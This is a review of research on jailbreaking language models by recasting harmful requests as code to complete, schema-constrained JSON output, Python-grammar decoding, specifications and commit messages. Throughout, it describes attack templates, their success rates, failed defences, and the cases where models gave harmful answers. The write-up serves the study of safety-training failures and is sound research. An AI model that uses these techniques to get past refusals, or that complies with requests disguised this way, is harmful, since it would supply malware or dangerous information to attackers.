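# Code, Structured Output and Verse as Ways Past a Language Model's Refusals

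## What a refusal is and what it means to change a request's form

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word). Companies that offer these models as assistants train them to turn down some requests, such as requests for help with a fraud or a weapon. A refusal is any answer, however worded, that declines a request. Researchers have found that a model may refuse a harmful request in plain conversation but answer it when someone writes it as program code to finish, a form with blank fields, a poem or a document with a fixed layout. This raises the question of whether models refuse a request because it is harmful or because it sounds the way harmful requests usually do.

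### Where refusals come from

A model gets most of its abilities from pretraining, in which it learns to continue text drawn largely from the internet. Some of that text is toxic or dangerous, and the model learns to continue it too (Peláez-González, Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues, 2025, *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*). Safety training comes later and uses examples or rewards to teach the model to decline harmful requests.

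The most direct way to teach a model to refuse is supervised fine-tuning. Developers collect requests paired with good answers and train the model to give similar answers. For a harmful request, the good answer is a refusal. *Characterizing Model-Native Skills* (2026) describes one such set, which has two harmless requests for every harmful one. Its refusals are picked at random from twenty stock sentences so that the model doesn't learn just one phrase. Other sets include a reason for the refusal. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) sampled an existing safety-tuning set and found that most answers containing a refusal open with it and then explain why.

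Reinforcement learning instead trains the model on its own answers. People, or a model standing in for them, score or rank several answers to the same request, and training makes answers like the better ones more likely. Under OpenAI's earlier method, the reward on a safety-related request depended on whether the model had correctly refused. For GPT-5, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, replaced this with a score on the answer itself, *r* = *h* × *s*, where *h* is helpfulness and *s* is compliance with the safety policy, each between 0 and 1. An answer that severely violates the policy has *s* = 0, so its reward is 0 however helpful it is. A courteous refusal that offers alternatives might have *h* = 0.5 and *s* = 1, for a reward of 0.5.

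Developers can also write down the principles they want the model to follow. In Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method, the model answers a prompt, criticises its answer against written principles and revises it, sometimes through several rounds. The revised answers then become training data, according to TDWI (2026), an education company for data professionals. Anthropic now also has its model Claude use the principles to write training conversations and rank possible answers. At OpenAI, Yuan and colleagues give the model the written policy, record its reasoning and answer, and then train on both with the policy removed from the prompt. Developers hope the model will apply such documents to situations nobody listed. An Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that models should "generalize and apply broad principles rather than mechanically follow specific rules". However general the principles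 are, the training still uses particular prompts.

Safety training reduces unsafe answers to ordinary test requests. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) followed Olmo 3, an openly published model, through its training stages. On SORRY-Bench, a set of harmful requests, the share of unsafe answers fell from 39.0% for the pretrained model to 3.0% after supervised fine-tuning. It rose after a round of training on preferred answers, and reinforcement learning then lowered it to 3.9% for the final conversational version. Each stage used different data as well as a different method, so these figures can't be used to rank the methods.

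The requests in such training mostly look like something a person would type into a chat window. Developers of K2, an open model, had six annotators write about 1,200 direct harmful requests and then added public datasets, several of which *LLM360 K2* (2025) describes as chat entries. Other kinds of source material also tend to end up as conversation. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) took harmful web pages and rewrote each as a dialogue in which a user asks and an assistant politely declines.

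*SafetyPrompts* (Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, 2024) has the widest count, covering 144 open datasets for testing or improving the safety of language models. It classes 88 as chat-style questions and instructions, 24 as multiple choice and 9 as text to complete. Röttger and colleagues explain that chat-style sets are common because people mostly use these models by chatting. The count is only indirect evidence about training, because 112 of the sets are for evaluation and just six consist of model conversations made for training. The review also left out datasets aimed at code-generating models, so it cannot show how rare code is. The largest companies do not publish their own sets, which may well be more varied.

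### Jailbreaks and the attack success rate

A jailbreak is an input that gets a safety-trained model to answer a request it would normally refuse. *SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a transformation that turns a harmful prompt *P*, which the model refuses, into a new prompt *T*(*P*). The test is whether the response fulfils the intent of *P*, because *T*(*P*) may look nothing like it.

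The usual measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests for which someone, or more often a judge model of uncertain reliability, labels the output unsafe. With *N* requests, and *S* equal to 1 for an unsafe output and 0 otherwise,

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} S_k$$

Suppose a tester puts 200 harmful requests to a model in plain chat and gets 14 unsafe outputs, an ASR of 14/200, or 7%. She then puts the same requests in another form and gets 86 unsafe outputs, an ASR of 43%. Because each request now has two versions, a matched pair, she can also see which requests changed outcome. For example, 10 requests might get an unsafe output both times, 76 only in the new form and 4 only in plain chat. The net increase is 76 minus 4, or 72 requests, which is 36 percentage points. Some developers report 1 minus the ASR instead, which *Olmo 3* (2025) calls "refusal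 accuracy".

An ASR means little without the number of attempts behind it. If a request has a probability *p* of succeeding on one try, the chance of at least one success in *K* independent tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. With *p* at 1% and 392 tries, the chance is 98%. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, measured this effect on Llama 2 7B Chat, an older open model. They sent 160 supposedly harmful prompts unaltered, sampled 50 answers to each at a setting that makes the output highly random, and counted a prompt as a success if any answer was unsafe. The ASR was 83%. An earlier study had reported 31% for single attempts at the same prompts, though with a different judge. So if a method tries 50 rewordings and keeps the best, the rewording deserves credit only if the method beats 50 repetitions of the plain request.

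The requests themselves need checking too, because an answer to a harmless question is not a failure of safety training. In one ten-prompt category of the same set, Chouldechova and colleagues found one prompt whose answer would clearly break the policy it was meant to test, seven that were borderline and two that were plainly fine.

### Content and form

The content of a request is what it asks for. Its form is everything else, and four parts of it matter here:

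- Format is the notation of the request or the answer: prose, program code, or JSON (a common way of storing data as labelled fields).
- Genre is the kind of text, such as a poem, a tale or a report.
- The task is what the model has to do with the text, for example answer a question, complete a fragment or fill in blanks.
- Restrictions limit what the answer may contain, such as a fixed set of fields or a ban on certain words.

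A harmless example makes the division concrete. Imagine a restaurant's assistant whose developers have trained it never to reveal the recipe for the house soup. Their training set holds a thousand chat questions about the recipe, each with a polite refusal. A customer who wants the recipe could go about it in several ways:

- As a chat question, he asks what goes into the soup and how to cook it.
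- As a function to complete, he supplies the opening of a small program whose stated job is to return the soup's ingredients and steps, and leaves the rest to the assistant.
- As a form to fill in, he sends a kitchen record with the soup's name already entered and empty fields for ingredients, quantities and cooking time.
- As a poem, he addresses a few rhymed lines to the cook, the last of which asks what is in the pot.

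The requests all have the same content, because a full answer to any of them would let the customer cook the soup. A change of form has worked only if the assistant's answer does that. If the assistant completes the function with "ingredient one, ingredient two", it has not refused, but it has not revealed the recipe either. If the poem is only about how the soup smells, the customer has changed the content and learns nothing about the effect of form.

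Several parts of a request's form usually change together. The function changes both the format and the task. The kitchen record does too, and it adds a restriction because it has no field for an apology. An experiment that compares chat questions with code may therefore find a large difference in ASR without showing which change caused it.

The thousand training examples fit at least two rules: "never give out the recipe" and "decline when a customer asks a question about the recipe". Both rules give the same behaviour on every example, so nothing in the set favours the one the developers intended. They lead to different behaviour only when a request comes in a form that the examples lack. Refusal that follows the narrower rule is surface-tied, meaning that the wording and form of a request trigger it rather than the harm.

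Something like this happens in real systems even without a change of format. Yuan and colleagues gave OpenAI's model o3 two prose requests for the same technical details about setting off a pyrotechnic material. o3 fully answered the one that read like an engineering exercise and refused the other, which was slightly more suggestive of bad intent. They attribute this to training that centres on the user's apparent intent instead of the safety of the output. This is a single chosen pair, and a reader could fairly say that implied intent is part of what a request means, even though both requests sought the same information.

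Several other kinds of jailbreak also leave the content alone but differ from changes of form. A cipher hides the words, so the model has to decode the request before it can recognise it; the customer might send his soup question in Base64, a standard encoding that turns text into strings of letters and digits. A request in a rare language is still readable, but few people know the language and perhaps few of the model's safety examples are in it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses this case to illustrate safeguards that fail to generalise. Role play gives the model a character to act, such as a cook with no secrets. Multi-turn pressure spreads the request over many messages, each containing only a small request. Optimized nonsense strings are sequences of characters, found by computer search, that shift the model's output when attached to the request. By contrast, any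 reader can see what is being requested in the function, the kitchen record and the poem, and each needs only one message.

The boundaries are not sharp, and other researchers draw them differently. Xu and colleagues sort attacks by mechanism and put CodeAttacker, which poses requests as code, in the same "strategy" group as DAN, a well-known role-play prompt. They put ciphers and rare languages in a separate group of attacks on model-specific flaws. This grouping is reasonable for their purpose, but readers can learn little about the effect of form from an ASR for "strategy-based attacks".

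### Two proposed causes

The idea that refusals depend on how someone asks goes back largely to *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), which proposes two reasons why safety training fails. The first is competing objectives, where a prompt makes refusing conflict with another goal the model was trained to pursue, such as following an instruction or finishing a task. The second is mismatched generalization, where the model can handle a kind of input that its safety training does not cover.

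To test this, they took 32 harmful requests, half from OpenAI's evaluation of GPT-4 and half adapted from Anthropic's adversarial tests. They tried each request on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 with about 30 jailbreaks and labelled the answers by hand. The table gives the share of requests that got a harmful, on-topic answer.

| What the prompt does | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Asks plainly | 3% | 0% |
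| Requires an agreeable opening to the answer | 22% | 0% |
| Requires a neutral greeting as the opening | 6% | 0% |
| Forbids the usual phrases of refusal | 25% | 16% |
| Encourages those phrases | 0% | 0% |
| Requires the answer as a JSON list | 34% | 9% |
| Asks for an encyclopedia article | 38% | 0% |
| Uses Base64 for both request and answer | 34% | 38% |

The evidence for competing objectives comes from comparing neighbouring rows. Telling the model to open agreeably worked better than telling it to open with a greeting, so an instruction about the opening is not enough by itself; it has to conflict with refusing. Forbidding the phrases of refusal likewise worked better than encouraging them, and this difference appears in both models. The difference between openings, however, appears only in GPT-4, where 22% against 6% is only seven requests against two, out of 32.

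The most telling evidence for mismatched generalization is that the safety gap appeared when models became able to read Base64. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave harmful answers to only 3% of the Base64 requests, and 91% of its answers were neither refusals nor usable, because it could not follow the encoding. GPT-4 could, and it answered a third of them. Mismatched generalization explains another result less well. When Wei and colleagues encoded only the request and let GPT-4 answer in plain text, the rate of harmful answers fell to 9%. That change should have mattered less if safety training simply did not extend to encoded questions.

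Wei and colleagues count unusual output formats such as JSON as cases of mismatched generalization, and the JSON row is the early result closest to a pure change of form. Their closest attack to verse, called "poems", scored 12% on both models, but it asked for several unrelated poems alongside a harmful answer in prose. That result shows the effect of distraction and is almost no evidence about requests in verse. Wei and colleagues could not inspect the training of either model, and they call their confirmation of both hypotheses indirect.

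Later work has mostly kept the two causes and refined them. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) attributes the mismatch to overfitting, since safety training uses far less data than pretraining and the model can overfit to patterns in it. Peláez-González and colleagues add lack of robustness, where the training data has safety examples for a type of harmful request, but too few for the model to keep refusing when the request is slightly altered. In the restaurant example, a training set with no poems would cause mismatched generalization, and one with only three misspelled questions would cause a lack of robustness.

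A single change of form can involve both of the original causes, competing objectives and mismatched generalization. The half-written soup function gives the assistant a job to finish, which competes with refusing, and it resembles none of the thousand training questions. Training on more examples of refusing requests written as code should reduce the mismatch, at least for code, but Wei and colleagues doubt that more data would remove competing objectives, because they attribute that problem to what training rewards.

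Claude v1.3 refused every harmful request presented as role play, apparently because Anthropic had trained it specifically against harmful role play, but other attacks still worked. It also refused a harmless control question, whose answer was "a unicorn", when asked through the same role-play prompts.

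## Harmful requests posed as code to complete

Language models are good at completing code because developers train them on large amounts of it. A programmer can type the first lines of a function, with a comment on what it should do, and the model writes the rest. Researchers have posed harmful requests as code for the model to complete.

### Malicious software and harmful text

Some of these experiments test requests for malicious software. In the restaurant example, the customer might want a program that copies the recipe file from the kitchen's computer, and he would do the harm by running it. Others test requests for harmful text that use code only as a container. The customer who sends the half-written soup function wants to read the recipe and may never run the function.

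Rewriting a chat request for text as code changes the form of the answer as well as the request. A request for software is answered in code either way, so researchers can change how they describe the program they want without changing the form of the answer.

Models may also have different baseline refusal rates for harmful information and harmful programs. Young and Moody (2026), in *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents*, review thirteen public sets of malicious-code requests and mention their own unpublished test of thirteen coding models. The models refused almost all requests for harmful information, but their refusal rates on matched requests for harmful programs were 4.5 to 71.8 percentage points lower. If that finding holds up, replacing "explain how this works" with "write a program that does this" lowers refusal by changing the content of the request, and an experimenter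 could easily mistake the drop for an effect of its form.

### CodeAttack

*CodeAttack* (Ren, Gao and colleagues, 2024), which later work uses as a starting point or a baseline, is about text inside code. It uses the 520 requests of AdvBench, a set of short harmful instructions. Most of them ask for text, though Young and Moody count 129 that ask for executable code.

Ren and colleagues put every request into the same unfinished program. The program stores the request as data, has a function that should turn the data back into a sentence, and ends with an empty list for the steps of the answer. The model has to complete the whole program. Each model got one attempt per request, at a setting that removes most of the randomness from its output. GPT-4 then judged the text from the completed list, and its labels matched those of human raters 95% of the time.

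The main experiment varied how the program stored the request. If the request were the harmless sentence "list the soup ingredients", a string would hold the whole sentence in readable form. A queue would take the words one at a time in their normal order. A stack returns its last item first, so the program would have to add the words backwards, starting with "ingredients". The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) for each.

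| Model | String | Queue | Stack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 94% | 92% | 84% |
| GPT-4-0613 | 22% | 28% | 80% |
| GPT-4-1106 | 12% | 32% | 81% |
| Claude-1 | 89% | 87% | 84% |
| Claude-2 | 24% | 36% | 84% |
| Llama-2-7b | 33% | 88% | 54% |
| Llama-2-70b | 40% | 90% | 70% |
| CodeLlama-70b | 93% | 93% | 82% |
| Average | 51% | 68% | 78% |

Ren and colleagues conclude from the rising average that refusal weakens as a request looks less like natural language, because safety training consists mostly of natural language. They also report that CodeAttack gets past the safeguards of all eight models more than 80% of the time. That figure is based on the highest success rate for each model, and no single way of storing the request reaches 80% on all eight.

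### Does distance from natural language weaken refusal?

Switching from a queue to a stack raised the attack success rate by about 50 points on the two GPT-4 models and Claude-2 but lowered it on the other five models, a difference the average doesn't show.

GPT-4-1106 fits the claim best, but code notation alone had little effect on it. In a smaller test with 50 of the requests, it gave no harmful answers to plain text. Its ASR was 12% when the program contained the sentence intact, and reached 81% only when the words were in reverse order. GPT-3.5, Claude-1 and CodeLlama-70b gave harmful answers to about nine in ten requests with the sentence intact, and moving further from natural language did not raise that rate.

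Another problem is that the stack reverses the order of the words, which makes them harder to recognise in any notation. The stack is therefore partly a weak cipher, and a model that fails to refuse may have missed the harm until it had already started on the task. Separating the effect of code from the effect of scrambling would require testing the same reversed words in ordinary prose, and the main results don't include that test.

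The falls have a simpler explanation. Ren and colleagues found that the weaker models often misread the stack and took the first word of the request for the whole task. The ASR therefore mixes two things:

$$\text{ASR} = P(\text{works out the request}) \times P(\text{harmful answer} \mid \text{works it out})$$

Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to 90% of the requests it works out, whatever their form. If it works out 98% of requests written as queues but only 60% of those written as stacks, its ASR is 0.90 × 0.98 = 88% for queues and 0.90 × 0.60 = 54% for stacks. The 90%, 98% and 60% are invented, but the resulting ASRs match Llama-2-7b's. A model can therefore have a lower ASR for one form because it works out fewer of the requests, without refusing more readily.

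Ren and colleagues then tested parts of the template. These tests used at most four models and the 50 requests, so each request counts for two percentage points. When a comment asking the model to rebuild the sentence replaced the function that does so, the ASR with a string fell from 92% to 60% on Claude-1, from 24% to 2% on Claude-2 and from 12% to 2% on GPT-4-1106. It barely changed on GPT-3.5. With a queue, the ASR on Claude-2 barely changed either (36% against 34%). Replacing the empty list with a comment had its largest effect on Claude-1, where the ASR fell from 92% to 42%.

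In the comment version, GPT-4 and Claude-2 tended to swap the harmful task for a harmless one. Given a request for a fake news article that could cause panic, for example, they wrote a list of healthy eating habits. Claude-1 tended to add ethical steps to its answer. The models had evidently detected the harm, though none of these answers looks like an ordinary refusal.

Another test put an ordinary sorting program in front of the request. The ASR for plain requests stayed at 0% on both GPT-4-1106 and Claude-2. Putting the program before the queue version of CodeAttack raised the ASR from 32% to 42% on GPT-4-1106 and from 36% to 54% on Claude-2. Nearby code therefore weakened refusal only when the request was itself part of the programming job. The increases amount to five and nine requests, too few to say how large the effect is.

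Rewording the prompt did little to weaken CodeAttack. Ren and colleagues had GPT-4 paraphrase the stack version before giving it to five models, and the ASR fell by 12 points on CodeLlama-70b, 6 on Claude-2 and 2 or less on the rest. They also tried a defence that makes random changes to the characters of a prompt and checks how the output changes. The defence worked only on GPT-4-1106, apparently because it searches answers for words such as "illegal", which that model often included in harmful answers. CodeAttack thus differs from the optimized nonsense strings, which depend on an exact sequence of characters.

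### Requests for malicious software

Models also refuse less often when a request for malicious software comes with code. *RMCBench* (2024) reports an average refusal rate of 40.36% when the request describes the program in words, against 11.52% when the model is asked to complete or translate malicious code. Completion and translation prompts both combined a description in words with malicious code, but their refusal rates differed, so refusal depended on the task as well as on whether the prompt contained code.

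Ouyang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Smoke and Mirrors*, used the same benchmark to test a way of hiding a request's purpose. Their instruction asks the model for an ordinary update to an existing program. The malicious purpose appears only in the commit message, the note programmers attach to a code change. The baseline was the benchmark's own prompts, which state the purpose openly. The table gives the average ASR across seven models, including GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3.

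| What the model has to write | Requests | Purpose stated openly | Purpose in the commit message |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of the code | 182 | 49% | 79% |
| The body of a function | 36 | 75% | 92% |
| A missing block | 64 | 96% | 98% |

Ouyang and colleagues describe the gain in the top row as 60.26%, but that is a relative increase, and the absolute difference is 30 percentage points. In calculating ASR, they count any attempt at the task as a success, even a function containing only a comment. The share of answers whose code matched the malicious purpose, a stricter measure, rose from 43% to 65% on average but fell from 31% to 19% on CodeLlama-13B, a coding model.

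Besides the commit message, the prompt gave the model the role of an experienced software maintainer and told it to return only code, so it is hard to attribute the whole gain to the hidden purpose.

In the column for openly stated purposes, the ASR rose from 49% to 96% as the researchers supplied more of the code. A model can evidently complete the code even when the prompt plainly states a malicious purpose. However, the three rows use different requests, and a model that adds one block to a nearly complete malicious program contributes less than one that writes the whole program. Some of the increase may reflect that smaller contribution.

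Code notation does not always lower refusal, and two benchmarks in Young and Moody's review found different effects. In JAWS-Bench, Saha and colleagues tested seven models as coding agents, which work on files and run programs as well as answer questions. The agents accepted 61% of malicious requests that came as text in an empty workspace. When the workspace held an unfinished malicious program, attacks succeeded about 71% of the time for a single file and 75% for several. In RedCode, by contrast, Guo and colleagues found that agents rejected risky operations more often when they were given in code than in natural language. This may be because RedCode's code spells out the dangerous operation, whereas CodeAttack's places the request inside otherwise harmless code.

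*SpecCloak* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a controlled comparison for software. Chen, Wang and colleagues wrote each of 104 malicious programming tasks in four versions, as ordinary prose or as an engineering specification, and with or without openly alarming words such as the name of a type of malware. They gave all four versions to five open models.

The models refused 74% to 100% of the prose requests that contained the alarming words and 38% to 66% of those without them. They refused only 0% to 9% of the specifications, even with the words left in. Removing the words therefore reduced refusals, but writing the request as a specification reduced them much more. Chen and colleagues also wrote harmless requests in both forms, and the models refused none of them.

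A specification gives the model a professional role, adds length and technical detail, and demands code with no explanation. Chen and colleagues say they cannot separate the effects of these changes. A model that doesn't refuse also does not necessarily produce working malware. When Mistral, one of the five models, received specifications without the alarming words, 53 of its 104 outputs were degenerate text.

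### Whether newer models still show the gap

The models tested with CodeAttack date from 2023 and early 2024. *CodeMimicry* (Liang, Huang and Chen, 2026) tested eight models from 2024 and 2025 on 50 AdvBench requests. In its method, another language model writes an unfinished program around the request, and the target model has to complete it. If the answer isn't harmful enough, the attacking model revises the program, for up to five attempts in all. GPT-5 chat scores each answer from 1 to 10, and only a 10 counts as a success.

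They also reran older methods, including CodeAttack and PAIR. PAIR is the most useful comparison because it uses a model to rewrite the request in prose, and here it also had up to five attempts.

| Model | CodeAttack | PAIR | CodeMimicry |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 36% | 32% | 90% |
| GPT-4.1 | 34% | 18% | 100% |
| GPT-5 chat | 6% | 18% | 96% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 20% | 4% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4% | 0% | 90% |
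| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 20% | 72% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 62% | 40% | 96% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44% | 90% | 98% |
| Average | 28% | 34% | 96% |

The original CodeAttack template is much less effective than it was, especially on GPT-5 chat and Claude Sonnet 4. Developers may have trained their models on it after it was published, or on similar code attacks. The stricter scoring may also explain part of the drop. But with new code in place of the template, the same two models gave harmful answers to at least 90% of the requests. If developers did patch this weakness, they seem to have protected their models better against a known template than against harmful requests in code generally.

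Repeated attempts explain only part of CodeMimicry's score, because 75.5% of the attacks succeeded on the first try. On 70 requests from HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, the average success rate was again 96%, though Claude Sonnet 4's was lower at 74%. The main comparison has no plain-chat condition, so it doesn't measure the gap between chat and code, and PAIR's prose attacks are only a stand-in. On Claude Sonnet 4, none of the 50 prose attacks succeeded, compared with 45 of the 50 code attacks, while on Llama 3.3 70B prose did almost as well as code.

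The attack's success depends heavily on the instructions around the code. On GPT-4o, Liang and colleagues got an ASR of 90% with their full instructions and 72% with a paraphrase of them. When they removed the part that rules out refusing, the ASR fell to 32%. With only the unfinished code and no instructions, it was 36%. So code alone got past GPT-4o about a third of the time, but most of the success depended on a sentence or two of prose. Forbidding refusals also worked without any code in Wei and colleagues' tests.

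There is less evidence for models from 2026. Chen and colleagues extended their specifications into an automated attack and ran it on eight models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6-terra, which is newer than any model in CodeMimicry. They ran the resulting programs in an isolated environment and counted a success only if a program did what the malicious request called for. The average success rate was 28.91%. This test is much harder to pass than a judge's scoring, so the figure does not show that newer models refuse more, and because it is an average over eight models, it does not show how the newest one did.

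### Untrained territory or a learned habit of completing code

These results have two main explanations. One is mismatched generalization, in this case because safety training included too few programming tasks. The other is competing objectives. Ren and colleagues propose that training on code teaches a model to finish whatever code it is given, and that this habit overrides refusal. The first explanation predicts that models will refuse less often when the code is of a rarer kind, and that safety examples written as code will help. The second predicts that refusal will weaken as the task becomes more plainly one of finishing code, even when the harm is obvious.

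Comparing programming languages tests the first prediction. Ren and colleagues translated their template, with the request as a whole string, from Python into C++ and Go. Claude-2's ASR rose from 24% in Python to 74% in Go, which they attribute to Go's small share of public code. But its ASR was also 72% in C++, which they list as a popular language. GPT-4-1106's results fit their account better, with 12% in Python, 16% in C++ and 40% in Go. GPT-3.5 and Claude-1 were at 90% or above in all three languages, too high to show much difference.

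Liang and colleagues found no such pattern on Llama 3.3 70B, where the ASR was between 96% and 98% in Python, Julia, Go and Java. Scores this high leave little room for differences, but the number of attempts did vary. Attacks in Python needed the fewest, with an average of 1.18 against 1.44 to 1.58 for the other three languages. If rare languages were the weak point, we would expect the opposite.

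The word "code" can also exaggerate how far these prompts are from ordinary language. CodeMimicry's programs describe the task partly in comments written in plain English. When Liang and colleagues removed the comments, the ASR fell from at least 90% to between 20% and 26% on three models. Removing them may have deleted the request itself, so the drop is weak evidence about refusal. But it does show that much of the harmful meaning was still in natural language, which counts against the idea that prompts defeat safety training by being distant from natural language.

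Several of the results above support the idea that models comply out of a habit of completion. CodeAttack worked better with a function to write than with a comment to follow, and better still when ordinary sorting code came first. Openly malicious requests succeeded more often when more of the program was already written. CodeLlama-70b, which had extra training on code, had an ASR of 93% with a whole string, against 40% for Llama-2-70b. But the tests of the template were small, and the requests for whole programs differed from the requests for missing blocks. The gap between CodeLlama-70b and Llama-2-70b shrank to three points with a queue, and the two models may also have had different safety training.

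Measurements inside the models give some support to the idea that they have a general tendency to implement things, but also suggest a narrower version of it. Chen and colleagues used harmless programming tasks to find a direction in each model's internal activity that separates requests for code from requests to explain or review it. Harmful specifications scored higher along this direction than harmful prose on all five models. On harmless tasks, an instruction to return only code raised the score even when the request was in prose, while arranging the request in separate fields barely changed it. This suggests that the demand for code as output may matter more than how much the request looks like code. Scores along a second direction, which separates writing code from copying it, rose on some models and fell on others, which fits poorly with a general tendency to implement things. Chen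 and colleagues add that they have not shown that the shift towards code output causes the drop in refusals.

Liang and colleagues examined Llama-3-8B's internal states and found that successful attacks produced states similar to those for harmless code, while refused attacks did not. They take this as evidence that safety training does not extend to code. However, they sorted the attacks by outcome before comparing them, so the result shows that the model's internal state differs when it is about to refuse. That would be expected whether or not their explanation is correct.

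To supply the missing training, they also fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on 500 CodeMimicry prompts, built from 50 harmful requests, and 100 harmless code samples. The ASR on attacks built from 50 other requests fell from 90% to 62%. Because the improvement carried over to new requests, it supports the idea that a lack of examples was part of the problem. The remaining 62% could reflect a habit that such examples do not remove, or just the small size of the training set. Training on a much larger and more varied set of harmful coding requests would help show which explanation is right.

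## Answers confined to a schema, a grammar or a list of options

An instruction to return only code discourages refusal, but a model can ignore it and refuse in prose. Software can prevent this by restricting which tokens the model can write. Developers have ordinary reasons to use such software, because a program that expects a record with certain fields may crash if it receives a refusal instead.

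### Asking for a format and forcing it

The simplest way to get an answer in JSON is to ask for it, as Wei and colleagues did in their early test. GPT-4 could still refuse in prose. However, asking is often too unreliable for software. *JSONSchemaBench* (Geng, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) contains almost 10,000 schemas, which describe the fields a JSON record must have and what each may contain. When a small Llama model was only prompted to follow the schemas, it did acceptably on the easier ones and much worse on the harder ones.

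Constrained decoding forces the format instead. It is software that lets a model write only the tokens that a given schema or grammar allows, where a grammar is a set of rules for what counts as valid text, such as a valid Python program. For each new token:

1. The model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, as it would without the software.
2. The software finds the tokens that could still lead to a valid output.
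3. It sets the probability of all other tokens to zero.
4. It scales up the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1, and the next token comes from these.

If *p*(*v*) is the model's probability for token *v*, and *A* is the set of allowed tokens, the new probability of an allowed token is

$$p_A(v) = \frac{p(v)}{\sum_{u \in A} p(u)}$$

and every other token gets 0. Zhang, Lu and Li (2026), in *Grammar-Constrained Decoding Can Jailbreak LLMs into Generating Malicious Code*, give an equivalent rule and point out that it leaves both the prompt and the model itself unchanged.

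Suppose someone asks the restaurant's assistant for the soup recipe. The assistant gives a probability of 0.97 to "I", the first word of "I can't share that recipe", 0.01 to an opening brace and 0.02 to everything else. A JSON record must start with an opening brace, so the schema allows only that token. The brace's new probability is 0.01/0.01 = 1, and that of "I" is 0. The high original probability of "I" has no effect, because the formula divides by the total probability of the allowed tokens only.

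The assistant can still write "I can't share that" in the ingredients field if the field accepts any text, but not if it accepts only items from a fixed list of foods.

A developer can restore the option to decline by adding a status field with two possible values, "answered" and "declined". Suppose the assistant gives a probability of 0.57 to "declined" at this field, 0.03 to "answered" and 0.40 to tokens that the schema forbids. Excluding the forbidden tokens and rescaling raises the probability of "declined" to 0.57/0.60, or 95%. Another assistant might give 0.02 to "declined" and 0.18 to "answered", and it would decline only 10% of the time.

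If a schema allowed only the value "answered", an assistant that would refuse if it could and one that would comply anyway would both write it every time, so their attack success rates (ASR) would be the same. To tell them apart, a tester has to give the model some way to decline and see whether the model uses it.

### Schemas that carry the request

An attacker who writes the schema can also use it to deliver the request. In *When Grammar Guides the Attack*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this on 13 models with harmful requests from five public sets, including AdvBench and HarmBench. The prompt looked harmless, while the schema contained some or all of the harmful request and dictated part of the output. GPT-4o judged whether each answer fulfilled the request.

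When the researchers sent the requests as plain prompts, GPT-4o gave harmful answers to between 1% and 34% of them, depending on the set. That rose to between 96% and 100% when they put the whole request in the schema. A filter that read the schema cut the average success rate of these attacks across three models from about 96% to 8%, but it did little when the researchers split the request between the schema and the prompt. On GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b, the split requests had average success rates of 94% to 99.5% without the filter and 93% to 98% with it.

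These gaps probably overstate the failure of safety training. About 94% of GPT-4o's answers to the plain AdvBench requests were short stock refusals, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to an external filter that replaces the model's own text. If they are right, the low baseline partly reflects that filter, and a harmless-looking prompt gets past it. A split request also works somewhat like a cipher, because the model has to put the pieces together before it can answer. GPT-4o-mini had a lower average attack success rate of 86%, apparently because it sometimes failed to put the pieces together, not because it refused.

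The schema also didn't rule out refusal altogether. Zhang and colleagues argue that safety training alone cannot stop these attacks, but the model writes freely after the required text and could decline there. They looked at the likely next tokens in one open model, Phi-3.5-MoE. Refusals dominated at first but stopped dominating as the researchers added more parts of the attack. The required text therefore seems to make the model less inclined to refuse, as the agreeable openings did in Wei and colleagues' tests.

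### The same request with and without a code grammar

Zhang, Lu and Li ran a cleaner comparison by changing only the decoding. They sent requests for malicious code to ten models without rewording them, once with normal decoding and once with the output restricted to a standard Python grammar. They used 182 requests from RMCBench and 320 from MalwareBench, a similar set. A judge model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, classified each output as harmful or not and, more strictly, checked whether the code would do what was requested. The table gives the results on RMCBench.

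| Model | ASR, normal decoding | ASR, Python grammar | Code fits the request, normal | Code fits the request, grammar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 27% | 83% | 23% | 62% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 60% | 93% | 46% | 76% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74% | 86% | 48% | 63% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 64% | 81% | 46% | 68% |
| Llama 3 8B | 60% | 63% | 36% | 39% |
| GPT-5 | 32% | 55% | 26% | 44% |
| GPT-5-mini | 28% | 53% | 27% | 40% |
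| gpt-oss-120b | 15% | 66% | 14% | 32% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 15% | 85% | 13% | 56% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 20% | 86% | 17% | 64% |

Across both sets, the grammar raised the average attack success rate from 55% to 82% on the five models the researchers ran themselves and from 22% to 67% on the five they reached through commercial services. Ouyang and colleagues' commit-message method, which the researchers ran for comparison, raised it by 16 points on the first group of models and 18 points on the second.

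The gain tended to be largest on models that had refused most. Llama 3 8B already gave harmful output for 60% of the RMCBench requests, so there were fewer refusals to overcome. On MalwareBench its ASR rose from 49% to 70%, but the share of outputs with code that fitted the request fell from 34% to 27%. The grammar made the model write code more often, but it didn't produce more malware that looked as if it would work.

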